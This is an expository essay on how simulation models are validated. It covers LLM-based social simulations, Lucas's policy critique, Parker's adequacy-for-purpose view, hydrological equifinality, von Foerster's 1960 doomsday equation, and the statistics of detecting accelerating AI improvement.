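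A model moves up the scale when its modeller makes a further claim that could be false. Two older models, built without language models, show the difference between the top two levels. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move when too few of their neighbours share their colour, and segregated neighbourhoods form even when the households' preferences are mild. Zhao and colleagues put it at level 2, because it offers a possible cause but its thresholds don't come from data. They give level 3 to a simulation of the Long House Valley in Arizona from the year 800 to 1350. It reproduces the collapse of the valley's population, using harvests estimated from tree rings and soils, and household sizes and diets taken from studies of Puebloan peoples.

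A model needs only some relevant evidence to reach level 3, so its mechanism may still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues leave each field to decide how much evidence makes a mechanism plausible enough.

Most simulations with language models are instead validated mainly by believability, meaning that people or other language models judge whether the behaviour seems realistic. A 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found this in 22 of 35 papers. If judges cannot tell the simulated users' posts from real ones, that is evidence about individual users, but it doesn't show why they became polarised. The cause might be the instructions in their prompts, the pattern of connections between them, the feed, or a combination of these. The language model's training data also probably included many accounts of online polarisation, and the model could be reproducing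 the pattern they describe. The posts might be equally believable in every case, but changing the feed would reduce polarisation only if the feed was a cause.

Zhao and colleagues found several papers that treated evidence about agents as evidence about societies. In one, the researchers showed that an agent could reason about fake news and decide whether to share it, and they took this to support their account of how fake news spreads through a population. They would need evidence about the population, for instance that the conditions that reduce the spread of fake news on a real network also reduce it in the simulation.

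The scale is hard to apply. Two reviewers independently scored 15 papers with an early version, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.207, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After clarifying the guidelines, they scored agents and societies separately. Agreement rose to 0.503 for agents but only to 0.255 for societies, and one reviewer put a simulation of the world wars at level 3 and the other at level 1. Zhao and colleagues then turned the scale into a checklist, whose questions are more useful than the score because reviewers agreed so little on the score.

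A simulation with a doubtful mechanism can still help people plan. Zhao and colleagues describe how a university's emergency team spent a year working with researchers on simulations that used language models. The team didn't trust the predictions, but the simulated people's mistakes prompted them to bring up things they knew and hadn't mentioned, such as the importance of wheelchair ramps in an evacuation.

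### Objections and replies

Nobody can observe a whole mechanism. Zeigler doubted that any amount of behavioural data could reveal a system's structure, and looking inside the system doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues explain why nobody will ever build a simulation with every mechanism confirmed. Confirming how something works at one level of detail raises new questions about how its parts work, and every test relies on several assumptions at once, so a failure doesn't show which of them is false. Eckerd and colleagues add that policies act on open systems, so a modeller has to choose an artificial boundary.

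But a user may need only the part of the mechanism that the action will affect, and people can sometimes test that part without observing it. Lucas couldn't observe anyone's expectations, but his account implies that a burst of spending will raise output less in countries where spending is usually erratic, because sellers there will attribute most price rises to general inflation. In 1973 he compared 18 countries and found this pattern, although it depended heavily on Argentina and Paraguay, where spending was very erratic. Ecologists do something similar in pattern-oriented modelling, where they test a model against several patterns at once. Such tests can rule out some wrong mechanisms, though several may remain.

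Another objection is that experts can agree about a structure and be wrong. Barlas writes that a critic refutes a system dynamics model by showing that one equation conflicts with a known causal relation, even if the output fits. This test relies on what experts currently think they know. Arakawa's colleagues thought they knew that a model atmosphere shouldn't conserve energy. In the early 1970s the leading econometric models implied a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, so checking the fitted Phillips curve against them would have seemed to confirm it. Barlas and Carpenter partly concede the point. They side with philosophers who hold that no observation is free of theory and that people justify knowledge by arguing with one another, which makes validation partly a social process.

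Modellers can limit the damage by asking experts for predictions as well as opinions. Someone who objects to an equation should be able to name conditions under which the model will go wrong, and modellers can often test it under those conditions. For example, the factory worker who rejects the clock program can suggest raising the arrival rate. If no such test is possible, expert opinion may be the only evidence available, but it deserves less weight than a successful prediction.

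The most awkward objection for Lucas is that the parameters he relied on may also change with policy. Economists call parameters like β and τ² "deep" because they are supposed to reflect tastes and technology, which governments don't set. Lucas expected β to be reasonably stable and saw no reason why τ² should vary systematically with policy, but he didn't test either assumption in the paper. Suppose erratic inflation makes shops change their prices at different times, so prices in different towns drift further apart and τ² rises from 3 to 9. The new slope is then 2 × 9/18, or 1. The economist who trusted the deep parameters predicted 0.5, and the old line had 1.5, so both are off by 0.5. But the economist is still right about what the government most needed to know, which is that 5 per cent inflation leaves average output on trend.

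Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses a more basic difficulty. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon had shown that Lucas's own criticism applies to the method he and Thomas Sargent recommended for evaluating policy. The method compares policy rules as if people expected whichever rule was in force to last forever. But economists make the comparison to advise the government to change the rule, and people who expected a change would already have taken it into account.

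These are good reasons not to treat any parameter as permanently fixed. But to be useful for choosing between policies, a model only needs parameters that stay roughly the same under all the policies being compared. Economists can look for evidence of this in countries and periods whose policies differed. If no government has tried anything like a proposed policy, they have no such evidence and must rely on theory.

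## Judging a model by what it is used for

Friedman wanted models that predict a stated class of events, and Lucas wanted models that help governments choose between policies. A third view is that people validating a model should always ask whether it will do a particular job of this kind for its users, rather than whether it is valid in general. Modellers have talked this way for decades, and Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) defines the idea exactly. She wrote it partly in response to a well-known argument that nobody can validate a model of a natural system.

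### The argument that validation is impossible

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) made this argument about models that governments use to justify controversial decisions, such as whether to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Official definitions of validation were ambitious. The US Department of Energy, for example, wanted validation to establish that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

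Natural systems are open, meaning that things outside the model can always affect the outcome. Suppose a woman says that if it rains tomorrow she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was truthful but incomplete. Groundwater models are incomplete too. A modeller needs to know how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but can measure this only in some places, and usually at a much smaller scale than the blocks into which the model divides the ground. Drilling enough holes to find out might change how the water flows. The modeller therefore fills the gaps with assumptions, and when a prediction fails, often can't tell whether the theory or one of those assumptions is wrong.

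A successful prediction is ambiguous as well. The woman might be at home revising on a sunny day, so finding her there doesn't prove that it is raining. Similarly, a different model might have given the same output, or two mistakes in one model might have cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with data can only partially confirm a model. They would prefer modellers to describe the fit as excellent, good, fair or poor instead of calling the model validated, and they think models are most useful for guiding further research. They expect the same to be true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

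The logical part of this argument gives no special reason to distrust simulations, because Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis by this standard. Anyone who takes validation to mean gathering evidence can agree with every step.

The practical evidence from Oreskes and colleagues is more worrying. Hydrologists often calibrated a model on half of their data and tested it on the other half. The model usually did badly on the test, so they adjusted it again, which made the test part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five "post-audits", studies that compare a model's old predictions with what happened later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. When a model matches the past but fails to predict the future, they write, it is usually because the modellers misunderstood the system or didn't anticipate a change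 in it.

### What it means for a model to be adequate

Parker agrees that past success doesn't guarantee future success, but she thinks that even "partially confirmed" is the wrong description. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they usually know from the start that their model is false as a description of the target, and it makes little sense to collect evidence that it is true. Counting every success in favour of the model as a whole can also lead people to trust its other results, including those that its simplifications have distorted. She proposes testing the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose, which can be true even when the model is false.

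She defines two kinds of adequacy:

- A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate in a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

A model can be adequate in a single instance by luck. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would usually have given her wrong answers about other changes in the climate. Someone deciding in advance whether to rely on a model needs it to be reliably adequate, which is what "adequacy for purpose" means from here on.

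Parker leaves open how likely success has to be, since that can depend on how much the goal matters. Some goals can be met to different degrees, and for these she uses the term "fitness". A model that reliably predicted sea level to within 20 cm would be fitter than one that reliably predicted it to within 50 cm.

Whether a model is adequate depends on the combination of target, user, method, circumstances and goal. Two of her examples show what these factors include. One is an imagined model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. The other is a real model of the Rhine delta; Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated this model in 2014.

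| | Storm surge | Rhine delta |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Sea level on the US coast near a hurricane | The water system of the delta |
| User | Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center | Analysts working with local stakeholders |
| Method | A set procedure for making forecasts | Many runs, to compare policies under several possible climates |
| Circumstances | No power cuts, and a climate like today's | A five-year programme to narrow down the options |
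| Goal | Predict whether the surge at certain places will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours | Screen and rank water policies up to 2100 |

A mismatch with any of these can make a model inadequate, however well it represents the target. An explanatory model can fail because its users cannot follow its equations, even if they are very accurate. A simplification that is harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions may amplify the errors of another. The method of calculation matters too, as Arakawa's colleagues discovered. A slower, more accurate model might have been worse for Haasnoot and colleagues, who needed to try numerous policies within the five years. They also valued a model that stakeholders could understand and analysts could easily change.

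Some purposes require misrepresentation. A modeller who wants to know how much a process contributes to the target's behaviour may leave it out of the model and see what changes.

### Evidence for adequacy

Evaluators can sometimes reject a model just by looking at its construction. Parker's example is a climate model that treats the ocean as a slab with no internal movement, so it can't show how the ocean's movement will change. A model's construction gives weaker grounds for accepting it. Haasnoot and colleagues checked that their model included the relevant variables, but a model can include them all and still combine them badly.

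They also tested components separately. For the years with observations, they checked whether the component that distributes water around the delta correctly put a set of important lakes above or below the levels at which serious damage begins. Engineers sometimes set a standard for such tests in advance, for instance that a component's output must be within 5 per cent of the observed value.

A direct test is to use the model for its intended job many times and count the successes. The result depends on the size of the sample and on whether the cases were unusually easy. A model that forecasts surges correctly only four times in five would still get ten out of ten about one time in nine. If "very likely" means 95 per cent, forecasters would need 59 independent successes in a row before they could say that a model below that standard had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so well. Forecasts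 for neighbouring towns during one hurricane aren't independent, so collecting enough cases could take many years.

Sometimes a direct test is undesirable or impossible. For example, a model that predicts where radioactive material will go if a nuclear reactor leaks can be tested directly only after a leak. Evaluators can instead test it indirectly by checking how well it traces other materials released in other places. But if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, good results are only weak evidence. In a different kind of indirect test, Haasnoot and colleagues changed the dikes in their model and asked whether experts and stakeholders found the resulting reductions in flood damage plausible.

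A model that projects what would happen under several climates can't be tested directly, because at most one of those climates will occur. People can eventually check a single long-range forecast, but only after they have made the decisions that depended on it. They can never directly check a projection for a policy that nobody adopted. A backtest is only an indirect test, because it shows how the model performs under past conditions and policies. Its value depends on how closely the future resembles the past.

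Evaluators of long-range and counterfactual projections have to rely on how the model was built, on its components, and on indirect tests. All three require them to judge which features of the target matter and which test cases are similar enough. Evaluators therefore need some knowledge of the mechanism to assess these projections, for which a model's forecasting record helps least.

Evaluators also have to decide how wide a range of conditions to test a model under. Analysts working on Yucca Mountain argued that tests under conditions irrelevant to the regulations waste money and can lead people to reject models that are good enough for the task. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this is sometimes true, but that testing a model under varied conditions can support the ideas behind it or show where it stops working. Their reply is especially strong for long-range projections, because nobody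 yet knows which conditions will be relevant.

### When errors cancel out

A component can be wrong and still improve the whole model. For example, a model might forecast how much water reaches a river after a storm. In one storm, 80 mm of rain falls and half of it runs off the land, so the river receives the equivalent of 40 mm. The model's rain component overestimates the rainfall at 100 mm, and its soil component underestimates the share that runs off at 40 per cent. The forecast is therefore 40 mm, which is correct, and it will be correct for every storm as long as both errors stay in proportion.

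If a colleague replaces the rain component with an accurate one, the forecast gets worse. It falls to 40 per cent of 80 mm, or 32 mm, which is a fifth too low. Suppose instead that the colleague leaves the rain component alone, and that developers pave over much of the valley, so that 75 per cent of the rain runs off. The river now receives 60 mm, but if the colleague measures the new share correctly and enters it, the model forecasts 75 mm, a quarter too much.

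If engineers rejected every component with an error above 5 per cent, they would reject both parts of a model whose original forecasts were perfect. Parker therefore argues that a component's errors may not count against a model if other parts systematically compensate for them. The compensation can also come from outside the model, as when weather forecasters correct a model's output for its known biases.

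This makes component tests harder to interpret, because the evaluator needs a hypothesis about how the model succeeds. The river model's rain component should give 80 mm if the model succeeds by being accurate throughout, but 100 mm if it succeeds by compensation. Parker sees an advantage here, since a test can reveal both whether a model is adequate and how. An evaluator who finds that the river model relies on compensation, for example, knows not to change one half of it alone.

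Such discoveries are much harder to make in a model with many interacting parts. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that climate models are subject to a form of holism, in which evidence bears on the whole model rather than on its individual parts. They attribute the difficulty to "fuzzy modularity", meaning that a climate model's modules look separate but interact in such complex ways that tracing an error to any one of them is very hard and may be impossible.

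In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), Lenhard adds that ordinary modelling techniques make the problem worse. Modellers use simple formulas to represent processes too small or complex to simulate, tune the numbers in those formulas, and add improvised fixes. Tuning could have produced the mistake in the river model. A modeller who adjusted the runoff share until the river received the right amount of water would have settled on 40 per cent, and the soil component would contain a correction for the rain.

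Climate scientists can find the sources of some errors. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, takes this as a sign that they have a working knowledge of how their models behave, even if they can't fully put that knowledge into words. He suggests that they state beforehand which errors they expect and keep a shared list of known ones. Still, a model's good record applies only to the combination of parts that produced it, so modellers who change one part should test the whole model again.

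### Where forecasts and mechanisms fit in

On this view, whether a model needs the right mechanism depends on what the user wants it for. The clock program is adequate for a foreman who wants to know when the factory's queue will be short, but not for a manager who is choosing a new arrival rate.

A user may also want a forecast to be correct for roughly the right reasons. Parker explains that such a forecast takes account of the main factors that determine the outcome, and she allows that a model's purpose can include this. For that user, the clock program fails even on an ordinary day when its forecast is perfect.

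The right mechanism can therefore be part of the user's goal or evidence that the user will reach some other goal. For the manager, knowing how the machine works is one reason to trust a model's answers. Someone who wants to explain why the queue rises and falls needs the right mechanism.

Parker doubts that a model could succeed reliably by luck. She suggests that a surge model might succeed partly because it represents the physical processes accurately enough. But a model can succeed for a systematic reason without having the right mechanism. The clock program, for example, succeeds because its schedule matches the machine's.

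Climate scientists have applied something like this view. Many models in a recent generation gave values for climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the earth's surface temperature responds to greenhouse gases, above a range that had been stable for decades. Yet these models represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on many other measures. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, scientists gave some of them less weight or left them out when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. A single verdict on each model would have meant either trusting the high estimates of warming or throwing away results that were probably useful.

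### Who chooses the purpose

This standard may be too permissive. Every model is adequate for some purpose, if only for showing how its own equations behave, so someone whose model fails at one purpose can choose an easier one and claim success.

Parker recommends a respectable version of this move. When evaluators can't show that a model is adequate for one purpose, she advises them to look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve and still of interest. The philosopher Joel Katzav argued that nobody can tell whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes to within stated margins. He concluded that scientists should drop the question of adequacy and ask whether the models reveal "real possibilities", which are roughly outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replied that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose.

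Oreskes and colleagues had already criticised a similar suggestion from the hydrologist C. F. Tsang. He proposed that if the data are too uncertain for a model to meet a performance standard, evaluators should adopt a more plausible standard that is still acceptable for the problem, and Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable. They made the same complaint about the Yucca Mountain analysts, who wanted models to be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations but left open whether the regulations were adequate.

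Parker doesn't answer this objection directly, but her account offers some protection against it. She asks evaluators to work out what would count as success before they judge a model. She also sets aside the weakest sense of adequacy, in which a model passes if somebody could sometimes achieve the purpose with it. And she wants more careful assessment when wrongly accepting a model would do serious harm, an idea that some regulators have turned into rules. If evaluators switch to an easier purpose, users have to make weaker claims. For example, users can't call a flood likely just because a model is adequate for showing that it is possible.

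Judging a model by its use doesn't prevent people from choosing a bad purpose. The rival standards, forecast accuracy and faithfulness to the mechanism, don't prevent this either, since somebody has to decide which outcomes the model should forecast or which mechanism it should represent.

A related complaint is that Parker gives convenience the same importance as accuracy. She accepts that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but replies that a model with the wrong practical features can stop scientists from reaching their goals, just as an inaccurate one can.

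### Adding up the evidence

Haasnoot and colleagues asked a series of questions about their model's design and performance, answered yes to all of them, and concluded that it was fit for its purpose. As Parker points out, they didn't explain why those answers were enough. She finds the same gap in philosophical work on climate projections, which lists the relevant considerations with little guidance on how to weigh them. She offers no rule of her own but suggests that theories of statistical evidence might help.

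A hypothetical example shows why a rule is hard to find. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is adequate, and the model passes three tests. An adequate model is three times as likely to pass each test as an inadequate one. If the tests are independent, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96 per cent. If all three rely on the same data in the same way, they amount to one test, and the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Modellers who have tuned a model's parts to fit one another often have trouble telling how independent their tests are.

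The objection is less serious when evaluators can test a model directly, because they can then rely mostly on its success rate. It is also less serious when they are rejecting a model, since one fatal flaw, like the slab ocean, can be reason enough. It matters most when someone wants to approve a model for long-range or counterfactual use, because the evidence is then indirect and comes in several kinds. Evaluators can still explain how much weight they gave each piece of evidence, so that others can challenge specific weights.

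### When builders and users are different people

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator knows who will use the model and why, but often nobody knows this. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that separation between data producers and users can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good evaluation tool.

Her target is Bokulich and Parker's extension of the view. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (2021), they propose judging data and data models by purpose too. A data model is a processed version of data, such as a global temperature record assembled from many local ones. Suppose a meteorologist adds up a year's readings from a rain gauge that misses some rain in high winds, and her total is 8 per cent too low. The readings were adequate for estimating the year's rain to within 10 per cent, but not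 to within 5. They might still be adequate for the harder task if she also has wind records and a reliable formula for correcting the loss.

The meteorologist can work this out because she knows her gauge, her goal and what else she has. Wallis takes her counterexample from microbiome research, the study of communities of microbes, where scientists use software to process genetic data. In *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025), a survey of more than 700 researchers in the field, many reported trouble using one another's data, including problems with processing and with metadata, the records of what a dataset contains and how it was produced. People who produce data for general use can't test the data for every later purpose, and a user with a specific purpose may not know enough about the processing to judge whether the data will serve it.

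The definition of adequacy can still be correct despite this objection, because the data either will or won't serve a given user's purpose, whether or not anybody can tell. Bokulich and Parker also include the user's information in one of their definitions, and they stress that a dataset's history is relevant to its evaluation. But people are supposed to be able to assess adequacy, and here the knowledge they need is divided between people who may never meet.

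Parker's earlier paper contains a partial answer. She allows evaluators to first assess how accurately a model represents its target in various respects, with no purpose in mind, and judge later what it is good for. The builders could assess the accuracy and publish the results, and each user could then judge whether the model suits their purpose. This would work only if the builders had found and reported the facts that a later user needs. Suppose a town council uses the river model, with its perfect record, to decide whether to let developers pave the valley. The council cannot know that the model will overstate the flood unless the builders have discovered and reported that the rain component exaggerates by a quarter.

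## When several mechanisms fit the same record

The river model forecasts the correct flow, 40 mm, because it assumes that 40 per cent of 100 mm of rain runs off into the river. In reality 50 per cent of 80 mm did, and a model that assumed 62.5 per cent of 64 mm would have done just as well. But if the developers pave the valley and the runoff share rises to 75 per cent, the three versions forecast 75, 60 and 48 mm. The flood defences the town needs depend on which version is right, and past flows can't show which one is, because all three fit them perfectly.

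### Equifinality in hydrology

Hydrologists often find that models of the same river basin forecast its flow about equally well, even when they give quite different accounts of how water moves. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that they should expect this. To represent rival ideas about what happens underground, modellers add processes, each with its own adjustable parameters. They rarely collect new data to determine the values of those parameters, so the number of parameters grows faster than the evidence that could constrain them.

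Errors in the data make this problem worse. At the end of a long dry spell, models often forecast too little water in the stream. A modeller can correct this by assuming that more rain fell than the gauges recorded. If the extra rain then leaves too much water in the soil, the modeller can assume that less rain fell in later storms. The output now fits, but the corrections may have little to do with real gauge errors. Beven adds that equifinality would remain even with perfect equations if modellers ran them with imperfect rainfall data and compared the results with imperfect flow measurements.

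A record favours one mechanism over another only if the record was more probable under that mechanism. If it was equally probable under both, someone who began by thinking one mechanism three times as likely as the other should still think so afterwards, however long the record is.

Standard statistics can hide the fact that several versions of a model fit the same record about equally well. The usual method assumes that one version is correct and that all its misses are random measurement errors. The relative probability of a version is then roughly its error variance raised to the power −T/2, where T is the number of observations. Suppose two versions are run against 2,000 daily readings, and one has an error variance 1 per cent smaller. The formula makes that version 0.99^(−1000), or about 23,000, times as likely as the other. Hydrologists would not trust those odds, because a different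 stretch of data could easily reverse the ranking.

Beven's alternative, developed with Andrew Binley, is generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE). In the version he recommends, the modeller sets limits in advance on how far a forecast may fall from each observation, allowing for measurement error. She then runs the model many times with randomly chosen settings and rejects every run that breaks a limit. She keeps all the rest, gives more weight to those that came closer to the observations, and uses the spread of their forecasts as the range of uncertainty.

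Statisticians have objected, fairly, that the limits and weights are subjective, so the resulting ranges are not true probabilities. But readers can at least inspect the limits, and GLUE doesn't select a single model when the data don't favor one over the others.

The method can also reject every candidate. Beven describes a hydrological study in which every setting failed ten of the thirteen limits, and another in which the modellers had to widen their limits by half before anything passed. In an early example from 1968, Frank Press generated five million possible structures of the earth's interior and tested them against the earth's mass, its vibrations and the travel times of earthquake waves. Six passed, though he dismissed three of those as implausible, and the standard model of the day failed. So equifinality is a matter of degree, and strict tests against data can reduce millions of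 candidates to a handful.

### The equation that predicted doomsday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Population models usually assumed that growth would either continue at a constant rate or slow down as crowding increased. The three argued that humans are different from fruit flies because they can communicate and so cooperate against nature. A larger human population would therefore grow faster in percentage terms. If the growth rate is proportional to a power of the population, the population follows a curve called a hyperbola, and their best fit was

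N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. On this curve each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before 2026.87, so the doublings come ever faster and the population becomes infinite on that date, which is 13 November 2026.

The curve fitted two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The three also calculated that Charlemagne, using the population estimates he could have had, would have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they had chosen the shape of the curve after seeing the whole record, so these calculations were not true backtests.

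The real test was how well the equation predicted later populations. The table compares the equation's predictions with modern UN estimates and with a baseline that assumes the population kept growing by 21 per cent a decade, as it did between 1950 and 1960. All figures are in billions.

| Year | Equation | Constant growth | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
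| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

The equation forecast world population fairly well for about three decades. It was 12 per cent too low in 1975 and 6 per cent too low in 1990, then 12 per cent too high in 2000 and 55 per cent too high in 2010. For the start of 2025 it gives 96 billion people, but the actual population was about 8.2 billion.

The baseline was closer in every row, so the equation had negative skill even in the decades when it forecast well. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, which uses today's estimates for 1950 and 1960 that nobody had in 1960. The equation's early accuracy was no evidence for accelerating growth, because steady growth would have produced much the same numbers.

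Demographers never accepted the paper. In 1961 Ansley Coale wrote to the journal *Science* that most of them had read it as a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. Von Foerster and his two coauthors replied that if Coale was still confused, he should ask a physicist to explain the equations. There was some reason to read the paper as a joke, since it gave the date as 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, even though the fit left a margin of five and a half years on either side. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. He wanted governments to control population growth.

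For a while, later commentators viewed the model more favorably. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists the articles that followed in *Science*, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calls the model surprisingly accurate and notes that the population was still ahead of it in 1994, halfway to the date. Anyone who judged the dispute by whether the population was keeping up with the equation would have thought the physicists were more accurate than the demographers.

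The demographers' own method, in which they project births and deaths separately for each age group, did better. In 1958 the UN used it to project a population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, within about 2 per cent of the UN's later estimate.

The equation failed because the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell as families had fewer children. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) attributes the hyperbola to a loop in which more people produce more technology and technology supports more people. On Alexander's account, the loop weakened when population growth slowed, and AI might restore it because money could buy AI researchers. Scholars still disagree about why birth rates fell. Proposed causes include schooling for women, lower infant mortality and family planning programmes.

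According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation, moving the hyperbola's doomsday date from 2026 to around 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17 also gives a reasonable-looking fit. A companion page, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a term that limits growth, and that version fits too. The population record is therefore compatible with doomsday around 2100, with no doomsday, and, at least up to the 1990s, with doomsday in 2026.

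### Telling acceleration from steady growth

The same question now arises about AI. If AI systems help to improve AI software, better software may bring faster improvement. The simplest equation for this is

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

where A is the quality of the software, c is a constant, and ε measures how strongly the growth rate responds to A. The growth rate is cA^ε. If ε is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, growth slows down. If ε is positive, the rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite after a time

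T = 1 ÷ (εcA₀^ε)

where A₀ is the starting value. Von Foerster's equation is the same law with people in place of software and ε close to 1.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied how soon an observer could tell whether ε is positive. For illustration, they set ε to 0.39, a value from a working paper on automated AI research, and chose an initial growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. With smooth progress, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. They don't expect this to happen, since an infinite value marks the point where the equation no longer applies.

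After three months, the accelerating curve is only 5 per cent above an exponential that started at the same rate. After six months it is 25 per cent above, and after twelve it is four times as high. An observer who didn't know the starting rate would find it harder to tell the two kinds of growth apart, because an exponential growing by 20 per cent a month stays within about 5 per cent of the accelerating curve for the first six months.

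Real progress also comes in irregular steps. Li and colleagues therefore suppose that improvements arrive at random moments and that each one multiplies A by the same factor, say 1.1. Under steady growth, the average wait between improvements stays the same, about 19 days with these numbers. Under acceleration, each average wait is about 3.6 per cent shorter than the one before. But each wait's standard deviation equals its average, so a 3.6 per cent change is too small to detect by comparing one wait with the next.

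The observer has the best chance of detecting the change if it accumulates. The arrival rate rises by a proportion ℓ after each improvement, here about 0.037. By the kth improvement the rate has drifted by about kℓ, and the evidence from that wait is proportional to the square of the drift. Adding up n waits gives evidence proportional to ℓ²n³, so the number of improvements needed to reach a fixed standard of evidence is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For an observer who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing real acceleration, Li and colleagues show that the number approaches 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) as ℓ becomes small. That formula gives 29 improvements here, close to the 30 from their exact calculation.

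Thirty improvements take 11.4 months on average, out of the 17.0 months expected before the blow-up. By then the software is about 17 times as good as when the observer started. The answer depends heavily on the size of the improvements:

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
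| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can get the answer early, with most of the time still remaining, if progress consists of many small steps, because the randomness averages out, but only near the end if it consists of a few large ones.

Li and colleagues designed this test to favour the observer. She knows the original rate of improvement, exactly how strong any acceleration would be, and that it would have begun at the start of her record. She also sees every improvement when it happens. She decides only once, because checking after every improvement would raise the risk of a false alarm. If she doesn't know the original rate, Li and colleagues suggest but don't prove that she would need about 1.59 times as many improvements. With steps of 10 per cent, that means about 48 improvements, which would take 14 of the 17 months. If she doesn't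 know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough for every possible strength, because a weak enough acceleration would be indistinguishable from none.

In practice, it is unclear what to count. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models, and a day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this episode to illustrate the gap between a published result and a working improvement. They also show that if every improvement takes some fixed time to deploy, the corresponding model never becomes infinite, though it still grows faster than any exponential. They warn that their numbers illustrate theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

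The result still sets a useful limit. Nobody who relies only on the same record of improvements can do better than the ideal observer, whatever statistical methods they use. Even she learns only that progress is accelerating. The cause could be AI doing research or companies buying more computers and hiring more people, and she needs other evidence to find out which.

### What can separate rival mechanisms

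Other evidence helps only where the rival models predict different things. The three versions of the river model predict the same flow but different amounts of rain left in the soil. With 40 mm running off in each, the version that assumes 80 mm of rain leaves 40 mm in the soil, the one that assumes 100 mm leaves 60 mm, and the one that assumes 64 mm leaves 24 mm. A council that measured the water in the soil after one storm might be able to reject two of the three.

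Ecologists have a general strategy for choosing between rival mechanisms. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presents it as a way to work out the internal organisation of systems of many interacting individuals. The modeller looks for several patterns in the target, preferably at different levels, such as the behaviour of individuals and the size of the population. She then tries each rival mechanism in the same simulation and keeps those that reproduce all the patterns at once. Modellers can usually adjust a wrong mechanism until it matches one pattern, but the adjustment is likely to spoil the match to another.

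Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey used the strategy in 2002 to study how trout choose where to feed. They ran a simulated stream under three different rules, in which the fish moved to wherever they would grow fastest, were most likely to survive, or had the best chance of both surviving and growing large enough to breed. They compared the results with six patterns known from real trout, such as how the fish move during floods and how they respond to larger competitors. Only the third rule reproduced all six. Data on where the fish usually feed would probably not have been enough to choose between the rules.

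The same approach would have exposed the doomsday equation early. In 1990 its population total was only 6 per cent out, but it implied that the population was growing by 2.7 per cent a year and speeding up, when the real rate was about 1.7 per cent and falling. The real rate had been falling for two decades, but the equation's total was still close because a total reflects all past growth and changes slowly. Even in 1960, if communication made populations grow faster, the countries with the most telephones and newspapers should have been growing fastest, but most of them were growing more slowly than poor countries. Von Foerster could have answered that his theory was about the species as a whole, but then he would have had only one population to test it on.

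Data on a model's components can also help distinguish between mechanisms that fit the same record. Rainwater often contains a different mix of isotopes (varieties of the same chemical element) from water that is already underground. Hydrologists measured the mix in streams and found that in many humid regions, most of the water in a stream during a storm had been in the ground before the rain began. For those streams, a model in which the new rain runs straight over the surface into the stream could match the rise in flow perfectly but be wrong about where most of the water came from.

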